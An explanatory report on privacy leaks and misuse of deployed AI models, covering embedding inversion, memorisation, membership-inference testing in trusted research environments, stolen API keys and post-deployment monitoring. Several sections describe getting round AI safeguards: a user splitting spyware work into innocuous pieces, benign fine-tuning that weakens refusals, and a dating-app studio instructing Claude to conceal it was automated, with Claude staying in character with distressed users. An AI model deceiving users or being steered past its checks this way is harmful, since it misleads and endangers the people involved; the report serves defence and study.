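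The objection about class averages doesn't apply to embeddings, because each one comes from a single note or photograph. Inverting embeddings can also expose people whose data was never used to train a model. A hospital that runs its notes through an embedding model creates a database of private information, even if the model was trained on no patient records.

The supplier of the embedding model can best test how much text an attacker could recover, but only the hospital knows what it has embedded. If the supplier describes embeddings as anonymous, the hospital may send them to an outside search company under weaker rules than it applies to notes. The hospital should give embeddings the same access limits and encryption as the original notes, and delete a patient's embeddings whenever it deletes the notes.

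Word probabilities can also reveal text. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* is about recovering a hidden prompt from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. If a hospital's assistant puts a patient's record in a hidden prompt and its API returns these probabilities, the record may not stay secret even if the prompt never appears on screen.

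### Training data repeated word for word

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) distinguishes inversion, which recovers the general features of a class, from training data extraction, which recovers individual examples. Language models are especially exposed to extraction because both their training data and their output are text.

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token in each document. For most sentences it does this by learning grammar and general facts. But no general rule predicts a patient's phone number, so the model can improve its prediction only by memorising the digits. Memorisation is more likely if the number appears in many documents. An attacker can then type the words that came before the number and let the model continue. If the model gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.9, it will print the whole number in about 35% of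 attempts (0.9¹⁰), compared with one in ten billion for a random guess.

The attacker also has to distinguish a memorised number from an invented one, since language models readily produce phone numbers that look real. Asking repeatedly can help, because a memorised number tends to recur while invented ones vary. The argument about ordinary inference hardly applies to this kind of extraction, because nobody could work out the number from facts about patients in general.

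Some older kinds of model can reveal training data without a clever prompt. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), which considers whether data protection law should treat models as personal data, points out that a support vector machine contains some of its training records. This type of model classifies items by comparing them with those records, which lie near the boundary between classes. A hospital that trains one on patient records and sends it to a partner also sends some of those records, even if both sides think they are exchanging only a model.

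A deployer takes on the risk of extraction when it fine-tunes a language model on its own records. Suppose a hospital trains an assistant on its discharge letters so that it learns the house style. The hospital's records system prevents receptionists from opening psychiatric letters, but the assistant was trained on all the letters, and its weights don't record who may see which ones. A receptionist who types the right opening words might get a passage from a psychiatric letter. Instructing the assistant not to reveal patients' details may block obvious requests, but the memorised text remains in the weights.

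The company that supplied the original model may know which training settings encourage memorisation, such as many passes over the same documents, but it hasn't seen the letters. The hospital knows the letters contain names and diagnoses but may think of fine-tuning as a way to teach style. In 2016, *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* criticised Google and Amazon for a similar gap, because their training services didn't warn customers that the resulting model might leak training data. It recommended that the services measure this risk, consider it when choosing a model, and tell the customer about it.

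The hospital could reduce the danger by removing names and repeated passages before training, or by using differential privacy if the assistant still writes well enough with it. It could also leave the letters out of training. The assistant would then look up a letter only when someone asked about that patient, after the records system had checked that the person was allowed to read it. This also makes deletion simpler. Once the hospital removes a letter and its embedding, the assistant can no longer find it, whereas removing a letter from a fine-tuned model may mean training the model again.

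## Misuse through a deployer's account

People who want to use a commercial model for a forbidden purpose need access through its builder or a cloud host. Some steal this access from an honest customer, while others become customers themselves and hide what they are doing. An honest customer can also make misuse easier by unknowingly weakening a model's safeguards while training it further.

### Stolen keys

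An API key is a long string of characters that a customer's program sends with every request. The provider charges each request to the key's owner, even if someone else sent it. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says the stolen access that supplies fraudulent resellers most often comes from keys that customers leave exposed in places such as public code, websites and the install files of phone apps. If a hospital's app calls a model directly, the app has to contain the hospital's key, and anyone who unpacks the app can copy it. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for such secrets. The hospital could avoid exposing its key by keeping it on its own server and having the app send requests there.

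A careful customer can still lose a key through somebody else. In several break-ins, attackers took organisations' AI keys from the companies that supplied their business software. Another group inserted instructions into an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the company's keys for several providers' models. A fake reseller of cheap Claude access passed its customers' requests to a different model while its software stole their Anthropic logins.

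Thieves can sell the keys, including to resellers that serve distillers, or use them for their own attacks. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation, at the key owner's expense and under the owner's name. In spring 2026 a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker's software rotated among the keys so its requests blended in with each owner's normal traffic.

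The account owner usually gets the bill for misuse. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month. In February 2026 someone ran up $82,000 on their key in two days, and the developers say Google offered no adjustment. A hard limit of $60 a day, about ten times their normal spending, would have held the loss to about $120. An alert might not have been enough, because most people would not read the email in time. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* puts the possible damage at $100,000 within minutes.

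In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accidentally exposed a METR API key while running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used the key for three weeks. The model's developer had supplied the credits free, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft. The $600,000 is what the credits would have cost a paying customer. According to The Stack, METR's staff were also used to odd error messages about usage limits because they often run large evaluations and test early versions of models. The developer could see the traffic, but heavy and irregular use was normal for METR, and only METR knew which evaluations it had planned.

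### Storm-2139

Sometimes the provider notices the misuse first. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. IT Pro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. Microsoft found that these people had collected the keys from public websites.

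Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at various prices, and the buyers made images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website the network depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The suit relies partly on the main American hacking law, which fits the use of a stolen key better than it fits a distiller's breach of contract.

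Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, although Azure checks both requests and results for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. The complaint also lists seven users of the stolen access, three of whom don't appear to have made anything forbidden. A content filter wouldn't be expected to stop those three, because their requests were unauthorised but asked for allowed content. The owners of the stolen keys could have spotted these requests by comparing Microsoft's usage records with their own.

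Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, makes each customer responsible for controlling its end users' access and for any use that breaks the agreement. The clause doesn't specify whether a thief counts as an end user. A customer can reduce the risk by telling the host in advance which servers will send its requests, how many requests to expect and what they are for. The host could then reject a request that uses a hospital's key but comes from an unknown machine. In return, the host should show customers where their requests came from, since a monthly total would not have exposed the hacker who spread requests over many keys.

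### The dating apps

A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as people who didn't exist. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from more than 4,700 of these personas to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. The apps were advertised as fully human.

CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes an app where users saw roughly three AI personas for every real person and couldn't tell them apart. The real people were gig workers hired mainly for video calls. They also followed users back on social media, which made the app seem genuine. For written messages, another company's model gave them three replies to choose from. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more, so longer conversations earned the studio more money. Other software invented likes and visitors, and tracked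 which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

The studio's instructions told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions are damning when read with the advertisement, but an honest companion app could use the same ones if it told customers at sign-up that every character was artificial. Claude received the instructions and the conversation but not the advertisement, so it could not tell which kind of app it was serving.

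Checking single messages doesn't solve this problem. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fraud after a message = odds before × P(message | fraudulent app) / P(message | honest app).

Suppose one role-play app in 100 is fraudulent. If fraudulent and legitimate apps are equally likely to send "Long day at work, how was yours?", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of fraud stays at 1%, even after another two million messages like it.

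The users' messages could reveal more. Suppose users ask for a video call in 30% of conversations on the fraudulent app, but in only 5% on the honest one, where they know no real person could appear. A single request raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 6%, which is far too low to justify banning a customer. Thirty requests in 100 conversations would make fraud almost certain. The builder can notice this pattern only if it knows that the 100 conversations belong to the same app. The studio bought access through resellers and used many throwaway accounts, which made its conversations harder to connect.

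Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange, which is a fair defence of the model's failure to detect the fraud but a weaker defence of some of its replies. A few users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and in a small number of sampled exchanges Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character when it answered. It could have dropped the role to help a person in distress without first deciding whether the app was fraudulent.

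Apple and Google had the advertisement that Anthropic lacked, because their app stores carried the apps. But the studio's software showed store reviewers a different interface and varied the code so that the apps would not look related. Payment companies handled the purchases, and other AI companies' models edited the profile pictures. If Anthropic had known which product each account served, it could have compared the instructions with the store listing. Requiring customers to name the product would let a builder make this comparison, though a dishonest customer could give a false name.

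Splitting up a task can also defeat checks on single messages. An Iranian user of free Claude accounts was building software to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

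Builders train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a deployer can accidentally undo some of that training. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, its tests may show that the model now writes better letters. The model may also have become more likely to write a fraudulent demand for payment when asked, but nobody at the hospital thinks to test for that.

Researchers measure this by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a September paper on the problem, has another language model judge the answers and calculates

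attack success rate = unsafe answers / harmful requests.

The rate at which a well-trained chat model complies with harmful requests starts near zero. *When Safety Routing Breaks* examines how it rises after fine-tuning on data that contains neither harmful material nor refusals.

Even fine-tuning on school mathematics can have this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Ordinary fine-tuning caused "substantial safety degradation" in both, though less than training on harmful examples did. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved far more of the models' safety, and the models still did competitively on the arithmetic. Much of this damage is therefore avoidable when teaching a model a new task, at least for models of this size.

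A model that refuses less may still register that a request is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a simple weighted sum of a model's internal numbers still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns this information into a refusal, which would explain why safety is both easy to lose and possible to restore. The November paper also cites a conflicting claim from a study of audio models, which found the same pattern in those models but asserted that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both the recognition and the refusal. If the recognition survives, a deployer that holds the weights might be able to use it to flag dangerous requests.

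Researchers also disagree about which harmless data does the most damage. In earlier studies, they have attributed the damage to examples that resemble harmful ones, unusual examples, similarity to the original safety training data, and data written as general instructions instead of a specific task. A builder therefore can't promise that a hospital's letters are safe to train on just by reading them. Somebody has to test the finished model, and a small test gives limited assurance. Even if the model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

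The builder has the safety test requests and the original model's score, while the customer knows that it has changed the model. When a customer fine-tunes through the builder's API, the builder can repeat the tests on the new version and report both scores. A customer that downloads the weights has to run the tests itself, so the builder should supply the tests, the original score and a warning that the score no longer applies after further training.

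### How closely to check a deployer

Builders could catch more misuse if they knew more about their customers and stored more of their conversations. Anthropic supports both measures for advanced biology. In one of its cases, a researcher used Claude to redesign toxins and described the work mostly as a search for treatments. Anthropic's biological safety filter let most of the work through by design, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't determine a user's intent from technical text, and that companies should offer such capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

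Another case shows how secrecy can protect a dishonest deployer. A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access, including some with links to military institutions. It sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the content. Anthropic began investigating after its filter blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending biology requests to more permissive models, which stricter checks at one company would not have prevented.

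Honest customers have good reasons to want the same secrecy. Microsoft allows customers with confidential or legally regulated data to apply for changes to its abuse monitoring if they meet extra conditions and attest to a specific use. A hospital that sends patients' notes to a model might apply. Monitoring also exposes people who never dealt with the builder. Users of the dating apps thought they were telling a possible partner about an illness, and their messages ended up in Anthropic's investigation. Companies may also hesitate to share details, especially if they are developing a product that could compete with the builder's.

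But most of the checks that would have helped in these cases don't require reading private conversations. A provider can spot a stolen key mainly from where requests come from, when they arrive and how many there are. It can start looking for an app that passes off machines as people by reading the app's public advertisement. It needs test scores, not the training records, to find out whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals. A hospital could keep its patients' notes out of Microsoft's abuse monitoring and still tell Microsoft which servers are allowed to use its key. The toxin research is harder to check, because its purpose may be unclear even to someone who reads every message. A builder has more reason in that case to insist on knowing who the customer is, and a customer who refuses can still use a less capable model.

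## Testing a model for privacy leaks before release

Builders can check a model for privacy leaks before they release it, and in Britain some of them have to. Many British researchers study health records inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computer system that the records never leave. Researchers log in remotely, but they can't reach the internet from inside the TRE or copy anything out. Before they can publish a table or graph, the TRE's staff check that it reveals nothing about any individual patient. A team that trains a model there needs approval from the same staff before hospitals can use it.

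A trained person can fairly easily check a table by reading it and applying a common rule that forbids figures based on fewer than five people, but nobody can check a model by reading its weights. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) cites interviews with staff at 14 British and 6 foreign trusted research environments (TREs), none of which had a mature process for checking models. DARE UK, a publicly funded programme for research on sensitive data, paid for a project called GRAIMATTER to develop one.

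The GRAIMATTER team considered three dangers. A careless researcher might save patients' records in the model file without realising it, a dishonest one might hide them there, and an outsider might attack the model after its release. The team found no report of a real breach through a trained model, but wanted checks in place before one happened.

Carelessness alone can cause a serious leak. In the programming language R, a common function for fitting statistical models saves the training data in the model file by default. Support vector machines need to store some of their training records to work. In a demonstration on public, anonymised data, the file for one trained to predict whether hospital patients would survive contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records. If the data had been confidential, anyone who opened the file could have read those records without mounting an attack.

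The recommendations allow researchers in that position to switch to another type of model, or to keep the model on a secure server and let approved people send it queries. A hosted model can be more accurate, because its builders don't have to weaken it to withstand inspection. But someone has to pay for the server, and other scientists can't examine the model to check the research.

### From request to decision

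Before a project starts, the TRE's staff set aside some patients' records and never show them to the researchers. This provides a group of patients whose records were certainly not used to train the model, for later comparison with those whose records were. The staff have to divide the data by patient, not by hospital visit. Otherwise someone with three visits could end up in both groups, which would make the comparison wrong.

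When the researchers ask to export a model, they hand over the file, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and a description of its inputs. The staff run the model on data from the patients they set aside. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it has probably overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training patients instead of patterns that hold for other patients. The staff also compare the size of the file with the size of the training data, since a model nearly as large as the data may contain it. They read the code, reject file types they can't inspect, and attack the model themselves.

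SACRO-ML, a free software package that began in the GRAIMATTER project as AI-SDC, automates much of this. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced the package. Its SafeModel component provides versions of common training tools that work like the originals but also check the researcher's settings against the TRE's list of limits. In GRAIMATTER's sample list, every leaf of a decision tree must cover at least five patients, much like the rule for tables. A random forest, which combines many trees, must meet the same limit and train each tree on a random sample of the patients. The package blocks the training of nearest-neighbour models because they consist of their training records.

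One limit for support vector machines in the sample list seems to be reversed. It requires a value called "eps" to be at least 10. If "eps" is the privacy budget ε from differential privacy, as the name suggests, the rule would reject the models with the strongest privacy guarantees.

Researchers can override the limits on settings, but the report to the TRE's staff records any override. The package also saves a copy of each model straight after training and compares it with the one the researcher submits. In one sample report, someone had trained a forest with leaves as small as two patients, then changed the recorded setting to ten without retraining. The settings now looked safe, but the comparison exposed the change, and the report recommended "Do not allow release". A person makes the final decision, and even for a model with safe settings, the sample report recommended only that the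 staff move on to the next check.

Other quick checks look at the structure of the trained model. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, adapt three of them from the rules for ordinary statistics:

- The training data should have at least ten more records than the model has adjustable numbers.
- Each training patient should share their output with a minimum number of others.
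- The model should never be completely certain. If it gives a group of patients no chance of survival, it may reveal that every member of that group in the data died.

SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* contains five warning flags of this kind. Each trusted research environment (TRE) can set the thresholds for these flags in a file that describes how much risk it will accept.

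### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simulated attacks mainly test for membership inference. GRAIMATTER gives an invented example of the harm this can cause. A model trained on data from a study of drug users predicts who will become insolvent, and charities use it to offer help. It gives the study's participants a probability close to 25% or 75%, and everyone else a probability close to 50%. A recruitment agency that discovers this can enter applicants' details into the model and reject those it identifies as drug users, whatever their finances.

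GRAIMATTER's simplest attack gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because someone who already had all the data it uses would have no need to attack. The staff collect the model's confidence scores for training patients and for the patients they set aside. They train a second model on half of these scores, labelled by group, to tell the two groups apart, and test it on the other half. The attack is meant to give a cautious estimate, and on average the estimated risk was higher than in versions with a less well-informed attacker.

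High confidence alone is weak evidence that a patient was in the training data. A good model will be confident about a typical patient whether or not that person's record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduces the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which corrects for this by estimating how confident the model should be about each patient.

The tester trains many "shadow" models in the same way as the target model, some on data that includes the patient's record and some on data that doesn't. For each one, the tester notes the confidence p that the model gives to the patient's true outcome and converts it to a logit, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logits from models trained with the record form one bell curve, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those from models trained without it form another, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The tester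 then takes the target model's own logit and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀).

A value well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. Suppose the target model gives 95% confidence (a logit of 2.944) to the true outcome for each of two patients, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Patient | Average logit, trained with the record | Average logit, trained without it | Λ |
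|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| Unusual | 3.0 | 0.0 | 76 |

The attack puts unusual patients at risk, because a model is rarely so confident about such a patient unless it was trained on their record. It reveals nothing about typical patients, since any model of this kind would be confident about them even without training on their records.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since testers usually train 50 to 100 shadow models, according to Preen and Smith. They also describe a version that needs less computation, in which the tester trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

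### Why average accuracy hides leaks

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 10,000 people whose records were in the training data (members) and 10,000 whose records were not (non-members). The attack flags 400 members and 10 non-members. Its true-positive rate is 4% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it flags members forty times as often as non-members. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the 4% of members it flagged and the 99.9% of non-members it did not flag, is only 52%.

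Another attack might flag 5,200 members and 4,800 non-members. Its balanced accuracy is also 52%, but the people it flags are only slightly more likely to be members than not, whereas the first attack is right about 98% of the people it flags. A tester who reported only balanced accuracy would miss this difference, even though those 400 people have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore now report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

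The 98% depends on half of the people being members. DARE UK gives a formula for other cases, where A is the share of members among the people the attacker is curious about, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates:

P(member | flagged) = A × TPR / (A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR).

An employer might use the first attack to check whether a job applicant was a patient at an HIV clinic. If one applicant in 100 was, a flag from the attack raises the probability from 1% to about 29%. That is far from proof, but an unscrupulous employer could reject the applicant because of it.

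The GRAIMATTER team added another measure, FDIF, for attacks that do poorly on average but succeed on the records they score highest and lowest. Suppose an attack scores 100 members and 100 non-members from 0 to 1. It gives ten members a 1, ten non-members a 0, and everybody else a random score in between. The usual summary is AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC here is about 0.6, which could easily be luck with so few people. FDIF compares the share of members among the highest scores with their share among the lowest. All of the top ten are members and none of the bottom ten are, so the difference is 1, the largest possible.

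None of these measures has a universal pass mark. The GRAIMATTER team recommends that the TRE agree limits in advance with the organisation legally responsible for the data.

### What the trials found

The GRAIMATTER team ran 1,066,950 experiments with seven types of model on public health datasets. The same settings could produce a safe model from one dataset and a completely exposed one from another, with the attack's AUC ranging from 0.5 to 1. It would therefore be a mistake to approve a model because similar ones had passed, and the team advises staff to run attacks on each model.

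Preen and Smith later found that the ranking of settings by risk is much more stable than the risk itself. They derived simple rules from one dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients and used them to predict which settings would be in the riskiest fifth on five other datasets. The main warning signs were deep trees, large numbers of trees and small leaves. The rules were right 91% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the type of model, but calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time. In the worst case, about a third of the warnings were false.

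However, false warnings do little harm here, because researchers could usually avoid the risky settings without losing accuracy. For random forests on one dataset, avoiding these settings lowered the best model's AUC on its own task by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A TRE can therefore reasonably discourage these settings before training, but it can't use the rules to approve a finished model.

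Similarly, staff could use the structural checks to reject a model without training 100 shadow models for LiRA, because LiRA nearly always found some leakage in models that failed the checks. But it also found leakage in many models that passed.

Preen and Smith also calculated how likely random guessing was to match the attacks' success for each of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only 451 results met the usual 95% standard, and at 0.1% only 97 did. Luck alone could produce that many in so many tests, so these results are weak evidence of leakage.

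They are also weak evidence of safety, because the datasets were small. One had 583 patients, split into three groups. With fewer than 200 non-members, a 0.1% limit on false positives allows none. If the attack flags four people and all four are members, guessing would do as well about one time in 16, so even a perfect record does not meet the standard. FDIF was significant in most cases, which suggests that many of the models leaked something. A builder with a few hundred patients should report how many it tested, because a low leakage rate may mean only that the test was too small to find a leak.

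### The checks in 2026

Several TREs now apply checks of this kind, including the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), whose staff helped to lead GRAIMATTER. According to HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, staff estimate the risk that a model contains individual records, rather than looking for definite proof of them as they would in a table. HIC attacks each model under worst-case assumptions, which produces a numerical report, and asks the researchers for details such as the model's AUC and file size. Another TRE, the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, published its own procedure, *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP*, in March 2026.

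These checks take skilled staff. For ordinary statistics, DARE UK expects software to approve about 90% of outputs, a non-specialist to review 9%, and an expert to review the remaining 1%. TREs don't yet have enough experience with models to sort them this way, and the GRAIMATTER team suggests that TREs share experts and charge researchers for the work. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the checks to the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak would do. Its framework has 28 statements covering a project from design to release. Each specifies who is responsible and whether the step is essential or desirable, so teams should be less likely to assume that another team is handling security.

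The software is still being developed. A follow-up project, SACRO, added more attacks. NHS National Services Scotland and four universities are among the contributors to SACRO-ML (2026), version 1.4.3 of the package, which was released in January. Version 2.0.1 followed on 25 September. SACRO-ML now supports most classifiers built with scikit-learn or PyTorch, two popular toolkits. Besides LiRA, it offers attribute inference, an attempt to fill in a missing fact about a patient, and a newer membership attack that doesn't need shadow models.

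The package's attacks are designed for classifiers, so they don't cover a language model that writes discharge letters. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes TransPECT, a 12-month project that will extend the package to text-based models and compare ways to reduce the risk of privacy leaks. The University of Edinburgh leads the project, which has £422,343 in funding.

### Planting a secret in the training data

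With a language model, the main worry is that it will repeat a private passage. A builder can test for this with exposure, the measure that Gupta and Galinkin considered too narrow for a general risk score. Suppose a hospital, before fine-tuning a model on its discharge letters, adds an invented letter containing the words "the key safe code is 7402", with the code chosen at random. After training, the tester ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each one following "the key safe code is". Exposure is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the planted code's rank, so it is about 10 bits if 7402 comes tenth, against a maximum of 13.3. If the model had learned nothing about the code, every rank would be equally likely, and a score of 10 bits or more would occur only about once in 1,000 tests.

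Scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion candidates and a maximum score of about 33 bits, so a score of 13 bits would mean the planted number ranked only around millionth. Ranking every candidate would take too long, so the tester would have to estimate the number's rank from a sample.

A model with a high score may still rarely print the secret. The planted code could be the model's top-ranked code with a probability of only 0.1%, ten times what chance would give it, and an attacker would still need about 1,000 attempts on average to see it. A low score doesn't rule out leaks, because real letters differ from the planted one. Some may appear in the data many times, which encourages memorisation. The hospital could plant several codes, some once and some as often as the most repeated passages in its data, and compare the results.

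Only whoever controls the training data can run this test, and they have to plan it before training starts. A deployer that receives a finished model has no planted codes to look for. A deployer that fine-tunes a model through a builder's API can add the codes to its own data. But it also needs the model's probabilities for text of its choice, which many APIs don't return. The builder could run the ranking for its customers and send them the score.

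### General toolkits

SACRO-ML is one of several free toolkits for attacking models, but "security testing" means something different in each.

| Toolkit | Mainly intended for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SACRO-ML | Classifiers trained on confidential records | Membership inference, attribute inference, risky settings |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Classifiers and other predictive models | Misleading inputs, poisoning, model extraction, membership inference, inversion |
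| ML Privacy Meter | Models whose training data the tester holds | Membership inference |
| ML-Doctor | Image classifiers, mostly in research | Membership inference, attribute inference, inversion, model extraction |
| Counterfit | Predictive models, including those behind an API | Mostly misleading inputs, using attacks from other toolkits |
| PyRIT | Chatbots and other generative systems | Harmful answers, evasion of safeguards, prompt injection |
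| garak | Language models | Prompt injection, evasion of safeguards, some leaks of training text |

Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021, before chatbots became widespread, and PyRIT in 2024 for generative systems. A hospital could learn a lot about misuse by running PyRIT on its assistant, but nothing about whether its sepsis model leaks patients' records. One of garak's tests checks whether a model can complete passages from well-known books and news articles. This can show that a model tends to memorise text, but to find out whether it has memorised discharge letters, the hospital would have to write a similar test using its own letters.

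The GRAIMATTER team reviewed twelve tools in 2022, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, ML Privacy Meter and ML-Doctor. Its ten criteria included documentation, ease of use, and how recently and often the developers had updated the tool. An abandoned toolkit lacks newer attacks and may not run with current versions of PyTorch, so a tester should check the date of the latest release before relying on a tool, and state the version in the report.

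### Laboratory models and public ones

Most published attacks were first tried on models that the researchers had trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues used SecurityNet, a collection of 910 public image classifiers, to study model theft and to check whether membership inference results carry over to public models. Researchers' own models are often less accurate than public ones. On one common dataset, the models in well-known attack papers averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models.

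The public models leaked little on two simple datasets of everyday objects and house numbers. One attack reached an average AUC of about 0.565, and another was mostly no better than guessing, although earlier papers had reported much greater success on the same data. But on photographs of 200 bird species, the first attack's AUC exceeded 0.8 for almost every model. Those models had overfitted much more, because similar birds are hard to tell apart and there were few photographs of each species. A hospital model that distinguishes many rare conditions, with few patients for each, may be more like the bird models than the house-number models.

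Laboratory tests can also understate privacy leaks. Some of the less accurate models from security research appeared to leak less than good public models that had overfitted to a similar degree. A researcher who tests a defence on one of these less accurate models could credit the defence with protection that comes from poor training.

Small choices in the attack's design also affected the results. On models that sort images into 1,000 categories, an attack that used all 1,000 confidence scores did poorly. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only the three highest scores, its AUC rose by 5.1% on average. Earlier work on simpler datasets had found no difference between the two versions, so a tester who followed that work would have underestimated the leak.

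They also tried three tools that look for backdoors. One, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the same answer to every image. It raised false alarms for 20.9% of the models trained on images of everyday objects and 13.7% of those trained on house numbers, assuming these public models were clean. The other two tools raised none. A builder who used Neural Cleanse to screen models automatically would have had to investigate about one in five of the clean models trained on everyday objects.

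These results have limits. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker part of the real training data, which makes an attack easier, and measured success by AUC, which can hide a severe leak affecting a few people. The study covered only images, while most hospital risk models use tables of patient data.

### What a pass is worth

A failed attack gives only a lower bound on the risk. If LiRA identifies 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model leaks at least that much, and a better attack might identify more. Smith and colleagues saw this with model inversion, where small changes to a standard attack greatly weakened a defence that had seemed strong. Preen and Smith accordingly say their tests can rule out a model as unsafe but can't certify one as safe. Differential privacy can give an upper bound, but it reduces the model's accuracy.

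The tests also need information that deployers rarely have. A TRE's staff hold the records, can find out which ones the researchers used, and can read the training code. A hospital that buys a finished model has none of this. It could ask the builder for two lists of the model's outputs, one for people in the training data and one for similar people outside it. SACRO-ML can run some of its attacks on such lists alone, so an independent tester might not need to see patient records. The hospital would still have to trust the builder to choose the two groups fairly.

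The hospital group that trains Epic's sepsis model has the records, and Preen and Smith tested models of the same general type. The group could set some patients aside and compare the model's scores for them with its scores for training patients. To run LiRA, the group would have to repeat the training up to 100 times with different patients, which is practical only if Epic's software supports this. Epic could add the test to the training process and give each customer a result for that customer's model. GRAIMATTER's public summary recommends the same practices outside TREs, for anyone who develops models on sensitive data.

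A pass may no longer hold after a model changes. If researchers retrain the model with a year of new patients added, the earlier test doesn't cover those patients. Combining models also requires a new test, because a set of models can be safe as a whole while one model in it leaks. The GRAIMATTER team recommends that TREs store the exact software behind each approved model so they can reproduce the model later. If the test report included a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a deployer could confirm that it has the version that passed.

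The team also recommends that a model leaving a TRE have an entry in a public register and a licence that states the permitted purpose and forbids attacks. A hospital can learn from these what it may do with the model, but to see how close the model came to failing, it needs the test report that the TRE's staff used.

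## Checking a model after deployment

Someone can still copy a model that passed every test before release, and a host can replace it with a cheaper one without telling the customer. A builder can look for copying by monitoring queries, or later by examining a suspected copy for traces of its own model. A customer can run statistical tests to check whether an API serves the advertised model.

### Checking one client at a time

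*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed monitoring the distances between a client's queries. Someone copying a model with few real examples often makes small, calculated changes to earlier inputs, so many of their queries are almost the same distance from an earlier one. Honest clients' queries are usually spaced more irregularly.

For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar earlier query from the same client that received the same label, and records the distance between them. Once it has more than 100 distances, it calculates a statistic called W, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, which the operator sets using queries from honest clients.

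On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks the team tried, with no false alarms, when its threshold was set to 0.96. It caught two of them within 130 queries and the third after 5,560. On a model that recognises road signs, the threshold had to be 0.87 to avoid false alarms, and PRADA then missed an attack the team had designed. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The 0.1% excludes a simulated car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which set off many false alarms.

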